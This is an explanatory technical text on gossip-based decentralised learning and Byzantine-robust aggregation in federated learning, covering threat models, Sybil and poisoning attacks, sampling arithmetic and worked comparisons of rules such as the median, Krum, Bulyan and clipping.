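De Vos and colleagues' own method, Epidemic Learning, combines random partners with the synchronised rounds of decentralised SGD, and they prove that it converges for such losses. All peers start from the same weights. In each round, every peer takes one SGD step, sends its model to $s$ random others, and averages the models it receives with its own.

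Epidemic Learning (EL) has two versions. In EL-Oracle, the peers form a new random network each round, with exactly $s$ partners each. This keeps the average exact but requires coordination, and the team's implementation used a central coordinator. In EL-Local, each peer chooses its recipients independently. Some peers then receive more models than others, so the network preserves the average only in expectation. The imbalance was mild in a simulation of 10,000 peers with $s = 13$, where peers received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds. For both versions, the bound on the number of rounds before the first term dominates is $n^3/s^2$, so it falls as peers send more models per round.

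The team trained an image classifier on 96 peers whose data differed greatly. The last column of the table shows how much each peer had to send before the classifier reached 64.32% accuracy, the highest accuracy achieved with fixed partners.

| Partners in each round | Best accuracy | Data sent per peer to reach 64.32% |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 others | 68.67% | 30.54 GiB |
| 7, fixed | 64.32% | 7.03 GiB |
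| 7, new each round (EL-Oracle) | 66.56% | 4.12 GiB |
| 7, new each round (EL-Local) | 66.14% | 4.37 GiB |

When every peer averages with all the others, each one computes the same average a server would, so the first row is also an estimate of server-based training. When each peer averages with seven fixed partners instead, the result is more than four percentage points worse, and changing the partners recovers about half of that loss. EL-Local does nearly as well as EL-Oracle and needs no coordinator.

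Fixed partners can also leave the network poorly connected by chance. In another run, de Vos and colleagues joined two halves of the network by only two links. After 3,000 rounds, accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary fixed network and 65.3% for random partners.

### Synchronous and asynchronous exchange

In synchronous gossip, each round lasts until the slowest peer finishes. In asynchronous gossip, each peer follows its own clock, as Boyd and colleagues' sensors do. The researchers analysed both and found that averaging time depends on the second-largest eigenvalue in the same way, so for pure averaging the choice is mostly practical.

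Asynchronous exchange has drawbacks for training. A fast peer takes more steps and passes on more of what it has learned, while a slow one may send a model based on old weights. Some versions of gossip learning give more weight to models that have had more training. Other asynchronous methods store separate variables for each neighbour, which use memory and go out of date between contacts. In *Fast and Efficient Asynchronous Gossip Algorithm*, van Elst, Fercoq and colleagues (2026) reduce this to two variables per peer, however many neighbours it has. They prove convergence for convex losses, which cover linear models but not neural networks.

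Peers can save messages by sending only when they have something worth sending. In tests on two small image datasets, the scheme in *Event-Triggered Gossip for Distributed Learning* (2026) stayed close to the accuracy of full communication with far fewer transmissions, and did better than fixed-schedule exchanges for the same traffic. Because peers in such a scheme are often silent, they can't treat a neighbour's silence as a sign that it has failed.

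### Gossip compared with federated learning

In the newest comparison, *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (September 2026), Ozturk, Atli and colleagues trained a network to find breast cancer in 277,524 small image patches from tissue slides. They divided the training cases among six simulated sites and ran at most five rounds. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one.

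In the main run, FedAvg scored 0.8801 and gossip between all six sites scored 0.8751. A hybrid, in which the sites gossip and a server periodically averages their models, scored 0.8811. In three further repetitions, FedAvg and the hybrid tied at 0.9082. Both scores were almost 0.03 higher than in the main run, so FedAvg's 0.005 lead over gossip in that single run is weak evidence that the server helped.

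Sparser networks did worse, and results on the ring depended heavily on the learning rate and on how much weight each site gave its neighbours. One setting tested gave a site's own model no weight, which on a six-site ring causes the endless alternation described above. Even when each site gives equal weight to its own model and those of its two neighbours, a six-site ring has a gap of only 1/3, so 13% of an initial disagreement can remain after five rounds. The ring might have done better in a longer run.

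Each round takes 12 model transmissions on the ring, 18 on a network with three links per site, and 30 on the full network. FedAvg with six clients also takes 12, six from the server and six back to it, but the server handles all of them, whereas each site on the ring sends two and receives two. At larger scales, gossip usually moves more data in total, but no single machine has to handle all of it. A thousand peers that each send to ten others make 10,000 transmissions a round, compared with 2,000 for a server that uses all thousand clients.

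*Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference, in favour of gossip. With eight participants learning to read handwritten digits, the decentralised system reached 97.16% accuracy in about 31 minutes, and the centralised one reached 89.83% in about 22 minutes. The lack of a server is unlikely to explain this result, because every participant was connected to every other and held the same mix of digits, so each peer could average exactly the models that a server would have averaged. A difference in the simulator's settings is a more likely cause.

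Other work mostly finds little difference in accuracy. *The Cost of Training Machine Learning Models over Distributed Data Sources* (2022) reports that gossip and standard federated learning reach similar accuracy, and that their energy use depends on the model, the software and the hardware. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracy equal or comparable to that of centralised training. Together with the 96-peer experiment, these results suggest that averaging without a server loses little accuracy in a well-connected network, but several points in a sparse one whose peers hold very different data.

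### Running without a server

A gossip network has no central point of failure. Colin and colleagues note that when some devices disconnect, information can still travel by other paths, though only if the network has them. Two failures in different places cut a ring in two, but a network with random partners routes around them. Ozturk and colleagues did not test failures, so their results don't show how much this protection would help a group of hospitals. If the hospitals already have a server they all trust, they have no reason to abandon it for the sake of accuracy.

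Without a server, each peer has its own version of the model, so a developer who wants to test the model or undo a bad round has to do it on many machines.

No peer sees all the updates, either. A server that receives 100 updates can compare each one with the other 99. A peer in the 96-peer experiment saw about seven models besides its own in each round, and a peer on a ring sees two. Plain gossip makes no such comparison, so if peer 1 in the ring example froze and kept sending 8, the other three would all drift towards 8.

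## Deciding how many bad participants to survive

Most robust aggregation rules have a setting for the number of bad updates they must withstand. The guarantee fails if the number of bad updates exceeds this setting. A higher setting reduces accuracy because the rule ignores more of what honest participants send. An engineer choosing the number needs a description of the attacker, called a threat model, and some arithmetic, because a server that picks clients at random will sometimes pick more attackers than usual.

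### Writing a threat model

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker by its objective, knowledge and capability. It treats one possible objective, general damage, as a serious threat to a commercial product, partly because such damage is hard to notice. A company whose model is right 80% of the time has no way of knowing that the model could have reached 85%.

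An attacker's knowledge depends largely on how it gets in. Someone who types false text into a phone keyboard never sees the model in training, which is separate from the one that suggests words. Someone who has broken into the app to write its updates sees the current weights whenever the server picks that phone. Neither would normally see other clients' updates, but an attacker with several phones can estimate them from the honest data on those phones. The threat model should also assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, since a defence that depends on keeping the rule secret fails if the rule leaks.

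An attacker's capability covers how many participants it controls, whether it can alter updates or only data, whether it acts once or adapts every round, and whether it can create new identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues define eight types of attacker by access, knowledge and timing, and argue that only two are realistic. One poisons its data before training starts and never sees the model. The other sees the model and writes new false updates each time the server picks one of its devices.

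The threat model in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker that controls 20% of clients and rewrites their updates to lower accuracy on all inputs. The attacker knows the aggregation rule and usually sees every honest update. The paper uses 20% because earlier papers did, which makes results comparable but isn't evidence of how many clients an attacker would control in any particular system.

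The number of bad participants in a threat model is the most that the system is designed to survive, and the true number may be unknown. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that the attackers' share can change during training and that separate groups can use different attacks in the same round. One group may send decoys to divert the server's defenses from another. The limit has to cover all the groups together, plus any devices that are merely broken.

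### Why no rule works at one half

Suppose ten clients are training a model with one weight. Five of them behave as if the best value were 0, and the other five as if it were 10. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 10 if the other five are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a fixed rule must give the same answer. An answer of 5 is wrong by 5 either way, and any other answer could be wrong by more. The attackers choose how far apart the two values are, so they can make the error as large as they like.

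Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove this with only two participants in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021). For any accuracy $\epsilon$, the Byzantine participant can copy the honest one's loss function and shift its minimum by more than $2\epsilon$, so that no answer lies within $\epsilon$ of both minima. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because the rule would still miss at least half the time when one of the two participants is the honest one.

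The proof assumes that the server has only what the participants send. If it also had trustworthy data of its own, it might be able to tell the two halves apart.

An honest eleventh client breaks the tie if the honest clients agree with one another. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the breakdown point falls below one half when the honest clients' data differ. Even in the best case, a server can survive at most one bad client out of three, or four out of ten. Ten peers without a server can survive only three, under the $3f + 1$ limit.

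### From the population to the round

The one-half limit applies to the updates that the server combines in a round. If an attacker controls 10% of a large fleet and the server draws 20 devices at random, it gets two bad ones on average, but in some rounds it gets five or more. Let $p$ be the attacker's share of the fleet, $m$ the number of devices drawn and $k$ the number of bad updates that the rule tolerates. The binomial formula gives the chance that a round exceeds the limit:

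$$P(\text{more than } k) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $m = 20$ and $k = 4$, the result is 0.043, or about 43 rounds in 1,000. The rule's guarantee does not hold in those rounds. For example, if the rule discards the four highest and four lowest values of each weight, a fifth attacker's value can stay in the average, however extreme it is.

A larger sample makes such rounds rarer, even if the rule still tolerates only a fifth of the updates:

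| Devices drawn | Bad updates tolerated | Chance of exceeding the limit | Expected number in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4.3% | 43 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.94% | 9 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.0007% | 0.007 |

This happens because the attacker's share of a large sample is usually close to its share of the fleet, which is 10% here. If the rule tolerated only 5%, a larger sample would make it more likely to fail. A larger sample also makes a plain average more likely to fail, because a single attacker can ruin it.

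The server could instead keep drawing 20 devices and use a rule that tolerates nine bad updates. Only about 7 rounds in a million would then exceed the limit. But in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) bound the error that Byzantine clients can cause under a well-designed rule. This bound grows in proportion to the share of bad updates the rule tolerates, and further training does not remove it. A large sample with a modest tolerance is therefore better for accuracy, though it requires more communication in every round.

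Allouah and colleagues also ask for more than a safe average round: they want every round of a training run to stay within the limit. A server that draws one client at a time from a population that is 10% Byzantine has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through even 100 rounds without drawing an attacker. For larger samples, they prove that some tolerance below one half is enough for all $T$ rounds, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, if the server draws at least

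$$\frac{2\ln(4T/\delta)}{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)} + 2$$

clients, with the fraction rounded up. For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to 26 clients when 10% of the population is Byzantine, 57 at 20%, 143 at 30% and about 600 at 40%. The formula errs on the side of caution, since the binomial sum shows that 20 clients would be enough at 10%. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30.

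Once the sample reaches a certain size, drawing more clients hardly reduces the damage attackers can do. Allouah and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, a sample of 200 clients already brings the error within a constant factor of the best possible.

These figures all assume that the server draws evenly from the whole population. In practice it can draw only from available devices, and an attacker can keep its devices always online, so $p$ should be the attacker's share of the available devices. In a small population, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the server not being able to draw the same client twice in one round.

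### Sybil identities

If anyone can enrol, an attacker can choose its share of the participants by creating false ones, known as Sybils. In a system with 1,000 honest clients, the attacker needs 112 Sybils to make up 10% of the total, 429 to make up 30%, and 1,000 to make up half.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) explains how an attacker can cheaply add many fake participants, called Sybils. A single computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, software that imitates a phone, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's device. The simplest attack in the paper requires only the model that the server sends out. The attacker chooses a useless model with random weights, and in every round each Sybil sends a large step from the current model towards the useless one.

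Sybils have no real data, which limits what they can achieve against a robust rule. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a way around this limit. The attacker breaks into a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to compute more convincing updates for many Sybils. They suggest that networks of cameras and home routers are exposed to such attacks because criminals already sell access to hijacked devices of these kinds.

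Capping the weight of each client does not stop a Sybil attack, since the attacker can enrol more clients. The operator has to make identities hard to obtain, for example by checking that each update comes from a genuine phone or by admitting only organisations that have signed a contract.

### How large a share is realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have assumed far too many attackers. In attack papers, the attacker commonly controls up to 25% of clients, and in defence papers up to 50%. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Buying that many cheap devices, at the paper's estimate of about $25 each, would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could rent hijacked phones instead, but would still have to evade malware scanners and keep the false training code up to date with the app. Anyone with that much access to people's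 phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

They put the practical maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. For a billion phones, that is 1 million and 100,000 devices, respectively. These figures are informed judgements, not counts of attacked phones. They come from surveys and a 2020 workshop at Google, where two of the four researchers worked.

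At these shares of compromised clients, none of the attacks tested reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on three datasets when the server used a robust rule. Scaling down any update longer than a fixed length worked about as well as more elaborate rules. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

They also claim that plain averaging copes well with attacks, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report in the introduction that, on handwritten characters, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10, but in the results section they give losses of about 5 and 2. They also measure an attack's effect by the highest accuracy the model reaches despite it. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server selects its first attacker after about 200 rounds on average. One malicious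 update can ruin a plain average, so a good score may partly reflect the rounds before an attacker was selected. An operator could go back to a copy of the model saved in those rounds, but that would not mean averaging had withstood the attack.

The study covers only attacks on overall accuracy. According to its appendix, simple label-swapping can plant a backdoor even against advanced defences, so a share of malicious participants too small to reduce overall accuracy may still be enough for a targeted attack.

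The case for assuming a larger share of malicious participants rests mainly on who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybils, or fake clients, and say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that large, well-protected services such as Google's keyboard can keep Sybils out, but argue that applications built on third-party software may not be able to. They divide earlier research into papers that assume attackers hijack less than 1% of real clients and papers that assume fake clients make up more than 10%. Researchers assumed both figures rather than counting attackers in a working system.

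The two positions are compatible because they describe different systems. Suppose a server draws 50 clients per round. If 0.1% of the fleet is compromised, a rule that tolerates two bad updates fails in about 2 rounds in 100,000. If 30% of the clients are Sybils, even a rule that tolerates 24 bad updates, the maximum for any rule, fails in about 2 rounds in 1,000. An operator with strong identity checks can therefore choose a rule that has a low tolerance and needs little computation. An operator that lets anyone enrol should first limit how many identities an attacker can obtain, because no setting of the rule can protect against unlimited Sybils.

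Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in consortia of banks or hospitals, whose members have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. In their simulations of 50 organisations, false data from customers had no effect even with plain averaging. But contracts do not prevent faults or break-ins, and in a consortium of three, one compromised member is a third of the participants.

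In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three sites training a shared detector for network attacks. One site swapped up to 60% of its labels, yet the combined detector's accuracy never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points, though this result comes from a single run. The detector took a majority vote among 300 decision trees, 200 of them from honest sites. A second bad site would have reversed the majority. They expect ordinary averaging to do worse because it has no such vote. A consortium should therefore plan for at least one bad member. Tolerating one requires at least three members with a trusted server or four without one, and more if their data differ.

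## Choosing an aggregation rule that limits outliers

Once an operator has settled on $n$ and $f$, it needs a rule to replace the mean. The candidates differ mainly in whether they look for outliers one entry at a time or compare whole updates. They usually give every client equal weight, however much data it reports having.

We can test aggregation rules on the seven gradients from the earlier example, where the mean failed. Five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two attackers send −10 each, so $f = 2$. The mean of the honest gradients is 1.04, and the mean of all seven is −2.11.

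### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The seven values in order are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The rule does not take $f$ as a parameter. As long as fewer than half the values are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each entry and averages the remaining $n - 2f$. Here it keeps 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.967. It requires $n > 2f$, and $f$ must be at least the number of attackers. If the operator sets $f = 1$, one −10 stays in the average and the result is −1.2.

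The attackers gain nothing by sending a number as extreme as −10. If both had sent 0.9, the median would still be 1.0 and the trimmed mean 0.967.

Both rules take little compute. The work per entry grows in proportion to $n$ for the median and to $n \log n$ for the trimmed mean, which has to sort. Both typically fail by erasing what only a minority of clients have learned. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every entry is 0, so the model learns nothing, although the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In a language model, some entries of an update are nonzero only when the client's text contains a particular word. If 40% of phones use the word, the median of those entries is still zero, and so is the trimmed mean of any entry that is nonzero for $f$ or fewer clients.

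### The geometric median

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so a remote update pulls it harder than a near one does. Without the squares, both pull equally hard. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is again 1.0 for the seven values. For the three clients with rare entries, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

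A server can approximate the geometric median by repeated averaging, since no simple formula gives it. The server starts from a guess, weights each update by 1 divided by its distance from the guess, and uses the weighted mean as the next guess. If the first guess is the plain mean, −2.11, the first three passes give −0.48, 0.37 and 0.75. Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), a method by Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, uses this procedure with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero when the guess equals an update.

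The geometric median needs no value for $f$ and works while attackers are in the minority. Each pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary average. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the total computation as $dn + d/\epsilon^2$, up to constants, for a model with $d$ weights and an accuracy of $\epsilon$.

Both kinds of median do badly when honest clients' updates form two distant clusters. Suppose five honest clients send −1, five send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but either median outputs 1. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ outputs 0.11.

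### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates and outputs one of them. Blanchard and colleagues, who designed it, first considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat the simpler rule. One sends −50 alongside the five honest gradients, and the other sends −7.47, the mean of those six values and therefore of all seven. The mean of a set of values minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks −7.47.

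Another possibility is to search for the $n - f$ updates that lie closest together, but with 100 clients and $f = 10$ there are about 17 trillion groups to check. Krum instead scores each update by the sum of the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. In the earlier example, each score uses three neighbours.

| Update | Nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
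|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (either) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| −10 (either) | −10, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 + 118.81 + 121 | 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. The two attackers send identical updates, but Krum scores each update against its three nearest neighbours, and each attacker has only one accomplice. Blanchard and colleagues require $n > 2f + 2$, which ensures that every attacker's score includes at least two honest neighbours. Seven clients is the minimum for $f = 2$.

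The server has to compare every pair of updates, so the amount of computation grows with $n^2 d$. A hundred updates make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million.

Krum returns a single client's update, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. If clients hold different data, the model follows one client's data for that round. Multi-Krum reduces this loss by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Setting $m = 5$ gives 1.04, exactly the honest mean, and $m = 3$ gives 1.03. Setting $m = 6$ includes one of the −10s and gives −0.8, so $m$ should not exceed $n - f$.

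The original proof for Krum also has a gap, which *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) pointed out. The proof treats an honest gradient selected by Krum as an ordinary random gradient, but Krum selects it by comparing the gradients, which changes its distribution. Allouah and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof that holds for any set of vectors, random or not. Their version of Krum adds up the distances from each update to its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself, and needs only $n > 2f$.

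### Bulyan

A rule that compares whole updates can miss a large change in one entry. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and honest gradients vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry. Two honest gradients then lie about 14.1 apart, because the small differences add up over all the entries. An attacker who can estimate the honest average sends that average with one entry shifted by 9. This vector lies about 13.5 from a typical honest gradient, so Krum selects it, even though the false entry is off by 90 standard deviations.

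El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan against this attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, summarise it as using Krum to select consistent updates and a median to refine them. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the update it selects, until it has $n - 2f$ updates. For each entry, it then averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to the median. The false entry in the example would be far from the median, so the server would leave it out.

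Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f + 3$ clients, so it cannot run on the seven-value example with $f = 2$, which would require eleven. The server can reuse the distances between pairs of updates, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of Krum. Bulyan typically wastes many of the clients' values. With 100 clients and $f = 20$, each entry of the result is an average of just 20 values.

### Norm clipping and centred clipping

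Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, keeps its direction, and then takes the plain mean. With $C = 1.2$, the honest gradients stay as they are and each −10 becomes −1.2. The mean is (5.2 − 2.4)/7 = 0.4, which has the right sign but is less than half the size it should be. If $C$ exceeds 2.6, the two attackers outweigh the five honest clients and the weight moves the wrong way.

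Clipping requires the server to choose a sensible $C$ but not to know $f$, and it takes about as much computation as averaging. One false update among 1,000 contributes at most $C/1000$ to the average, which helps explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues found clipping about as good as more elaborate rules when attackers were very rare. Parsa and colleagues assume in their proof that no false update is longer than the longest honest one, and they rely on clipping to enforce this. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so the damage grows steadily with the attackers' share.

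Centred clipping limits how far each update lies from a reference vector $v$, usually one carried over from earlier rounds. Yue and colleagues write the clipped form of an update $x$ as

$$v + \min\left(1, \frac{\rho}{\lVert x - v\rVert}\right)(x - v),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. The server averages the clipped updates. With $v = 1.0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the honest differences of −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 pass unchanged, and each attacker's −11 becomes −0.5. The seven differences add up to −0.8, so the result is 1.0 − 0.8/7 = 0.886.

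The rule needs more passes when it starts from a poor reference. Starting from 0 with the same radius, the server clips every update and reaches only 0.21 after one pass. More passes don't necessarily help when the reference is good. Starting from 1.0, the server eventually settles at 0.84, which is further from the honest mean than its result after the first pass.

The radius is difficult to choose. A very large one turns the rule into the plain mean, and one near zero hardly moves the reference. According to Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, the radius in the original theory cannot be computed in practice because it depends on how much the honest updates vary. Centred clipping approximates an estimator that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, and they use this connection to design a version that sets its own radius.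 At each pass, the server sorts the updates by distance from its current guess and uses the $2f$-th largest distance as the radius. It then divides the sum of the clipped differences by $n - f$ instead of $n$. In the example, the fourth-largest distance from 1.0 is 0.1, and the first pass gives 0.98. Further passes settle at 0.967, the same as the trimmed mean. This version needs a value for $f$ and more than $3f$ clients in total.

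### Spectral filtering

When attackers push in the same direction, the updates vary more along it. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest out along it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced a well-known version, divide-and-conquer (DnC), in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). The server picks a random sample of entries and subtracts the mean from each update. It then finds the direction of greatest variation and scores each update by the square of its component in that direction. It discards the $f$ highest scorers, or a chosen multiple of $f$. The server repeats this several times with fresh samples and averages only the updates that survive every repetition.

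When each update is a single number, there is only one direction in which to measure outliers, so a client's score is its squared distance from the mean of −2.11. The attackers score 62.2 each, and the honest clients score between 9.1 and 11.0. Removing the two highest-scoring updates leaves a mean of 1.04.

Allouah and colleagues note that the computation needed for spectral methods grows faster than linearly with $d$, whereas for simpler rules it grows linearly. DnC samples entries to reduce this computation. The filter fails when honest clients vary more than the attackers do. For example, if a few hospitals with unusual patients make honest updates differ widely in one direction, and the attackers make a smaller shift in another, the filter discards those hospitals' updates. It also discards its full quota of updates in rounds with no attackers.

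### A common measure of robustness

One example cannot rank these rules, since another set of numbers might favour a different one. Current theory therefore uses a property that must hold for every possible set of updates. Allouah and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2,$$

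where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error. On the right is a constant, $\kappa$, times the spread of the group, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their own average. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest.

In the seven-value example, the honest spread is 0.0104. The trimmed mean has a squared error of 0.0054, about half the spread. The plain mean has a squared error of 9.95, more than 950 times the spread, and the attackers could make that error as large as they liked.

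No rule can make $\kappa$ zero. Suppose five clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two are Byzantine, the honest values have zero spread, so the rule must output 0. But two of the clients that sent 0 might be Byzantine instead. The honest values would then be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.24. An output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, which is two-thirds of the spread. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ shows that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$.

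In this table, the figure for adaptive clipping comes from Gaucher and colleagues and the rest from Allouah and colleagues. Lower constants are better.

| Rule | $\kappa$ | $n=7$, $f=2$ | $n=100$, $f=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Clipping with adaptive radius | $\frac{2f}{n-3f}$ | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.7 | 0.84 |
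| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 10 | 6.8 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 11 | 5.1 |

The adaptive clipping constant is the value the rule approaches after enough passes. All the constants describe the worst case; on the seven values, the median did better than the trimmed mean.

More importantly, as attackers become rarer and $f/n$ shrinks, the constants for adaptive clipping and the trimmed mean approach zero, but those for Krum and the medians do not. Better proofs could lower the constants for Krum and the medians, but not below ⅓. The example with two camps shows why, since one attacker moves the median by the full standard deviation of the honest values, even with a thousand honest clients. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum or a median removes most of the disadvantage.

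Norm clipping and centred clipping with a fixed radius do not satisfy the definition for any $\kappa$. If the five honest clients all send 1.0, their spread is zero, so a rule that satisfies it must return exactly 1.0. Centred clipping with a radius of 0.5 returns 0.857, even if it starts at 1.0.

Overestimating $f$ weakens these guarantees, though sometimes only slightly. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum run with an estimate $\hat{f}$, and finds a constant of at most $6(n-f)/(n-f-\hat{f})$. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, raising the estimate from 10 to 40 increases this bound from 6.8 to 10.8. An operator unsure of $f$ should therefore overestimate it rather than underestimate it.

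### How the number of weights matters

None of the constants in the table contains $d$, the number of weights. Earlier analyses of the coordinate-wise median had a factor that could grow with $\sqrt{d}$, and Allouah and colleagues removed it. But the error that the definition allows still depends on $d$, because the spread is the sum of the variances of all the entries. If each entry of the honest updates has a standard deviation of 0.001, the spread is 1 for a model with a million weights and 1,000 for a model with a billion. The same $\kappa$ therefore allows an error vector about 32 times as long for the larger model.

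A longer error does no extra harm if the gradient grows at the same rate. Blanchard and colleagues' condition for Krum shows when it does. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry and a true gradient $g$, they require

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert,$$

where $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $f$ and is about 7.3 for seven clients with $f = 2$. If every entry of the gradient has the same size, $\lVert g \rVert$ also grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and the condition says only that each entry must be more than 7.3 times its noise. If the gradient is concentrated in 1% of the entries while the noise affects all of them, those entries must be 73 times their noise. Large models are therefore hardest to protect when only a small part of the model has something to learn. Bigger batches help, since a batch 100 times larger cuts $\sigma$ to a tenth.

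Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of robustness hides this dependence, and note that methods from high-dimensional statistics can achieve an error that does not grow with $d$. Spectral filters, which are among these methods, limit the variation along the single direction where it is largest instead of the total over all directions. The total is much larger when noise is spread evenly over a billion entries.

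### Why a small error can still reverse a step

An aggregation rule can return a value close to the mean of the honest gradients and still move the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the honest gradients for one weight are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers each send −0.2.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest mean | 0.1 |
| Plain mean of all seven | 0.014 |
| Median | −0.1 |
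| Trimmed mean | −0.067 |
| Krum | −0.2 |
| Multi-Krum keeping five | −0.16 |

Every robust rule in the table gives an estimate with the wrong sign, while the plain mean gets the sign right. However, all the errors are smaller than the standard deviation of the honest gradients (0.34), so no rule has violated its guarantee. The guarantee only limits the distance from the honest mean. Here zero is within that distance, so an estimate can meet the guarantee and still have the wrong sign.

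The attack in the example is inner product manipulation, in which the attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number (here −2). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that the median and Krum limit only the distance to the honest mean. They do not ensure a positive inner product with the true gradient, which would mean that the two vectors make an acute angle. Ensuring this requires the error to be shorter than the gradient, as in Blanchard and colleagues' first condition for SGD. The error is often shorter early in training, because the gradient is long. As the model improves, the gradient shrinks, but the error may not, because clients' updates still differ when their data differ.

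A distance guarantee therefore promises progress only up to a point. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a robust rule reaches a model whose squared gradient is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\Delta}{T}.$$

Here $G^2$ is the largest spread of the honest gradients at any model, $L$ limits how quickly gradients can change, $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $T$ is the number of steps. More training shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first. With 100 clients and $f = 10$, training could stall at a gradient of length $1.8G$ under the trimmed mean and $5.2G$ under Krum. If honest gradients agree exactly, $G$ is zero, so the first term is zero for any finite $\kappa$.

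The theorem assumes that clients compute gradients over all their data. When they use small batches, the result holds only on average, and clients need momentum, a running average of their past gradients, to reduce the noise.

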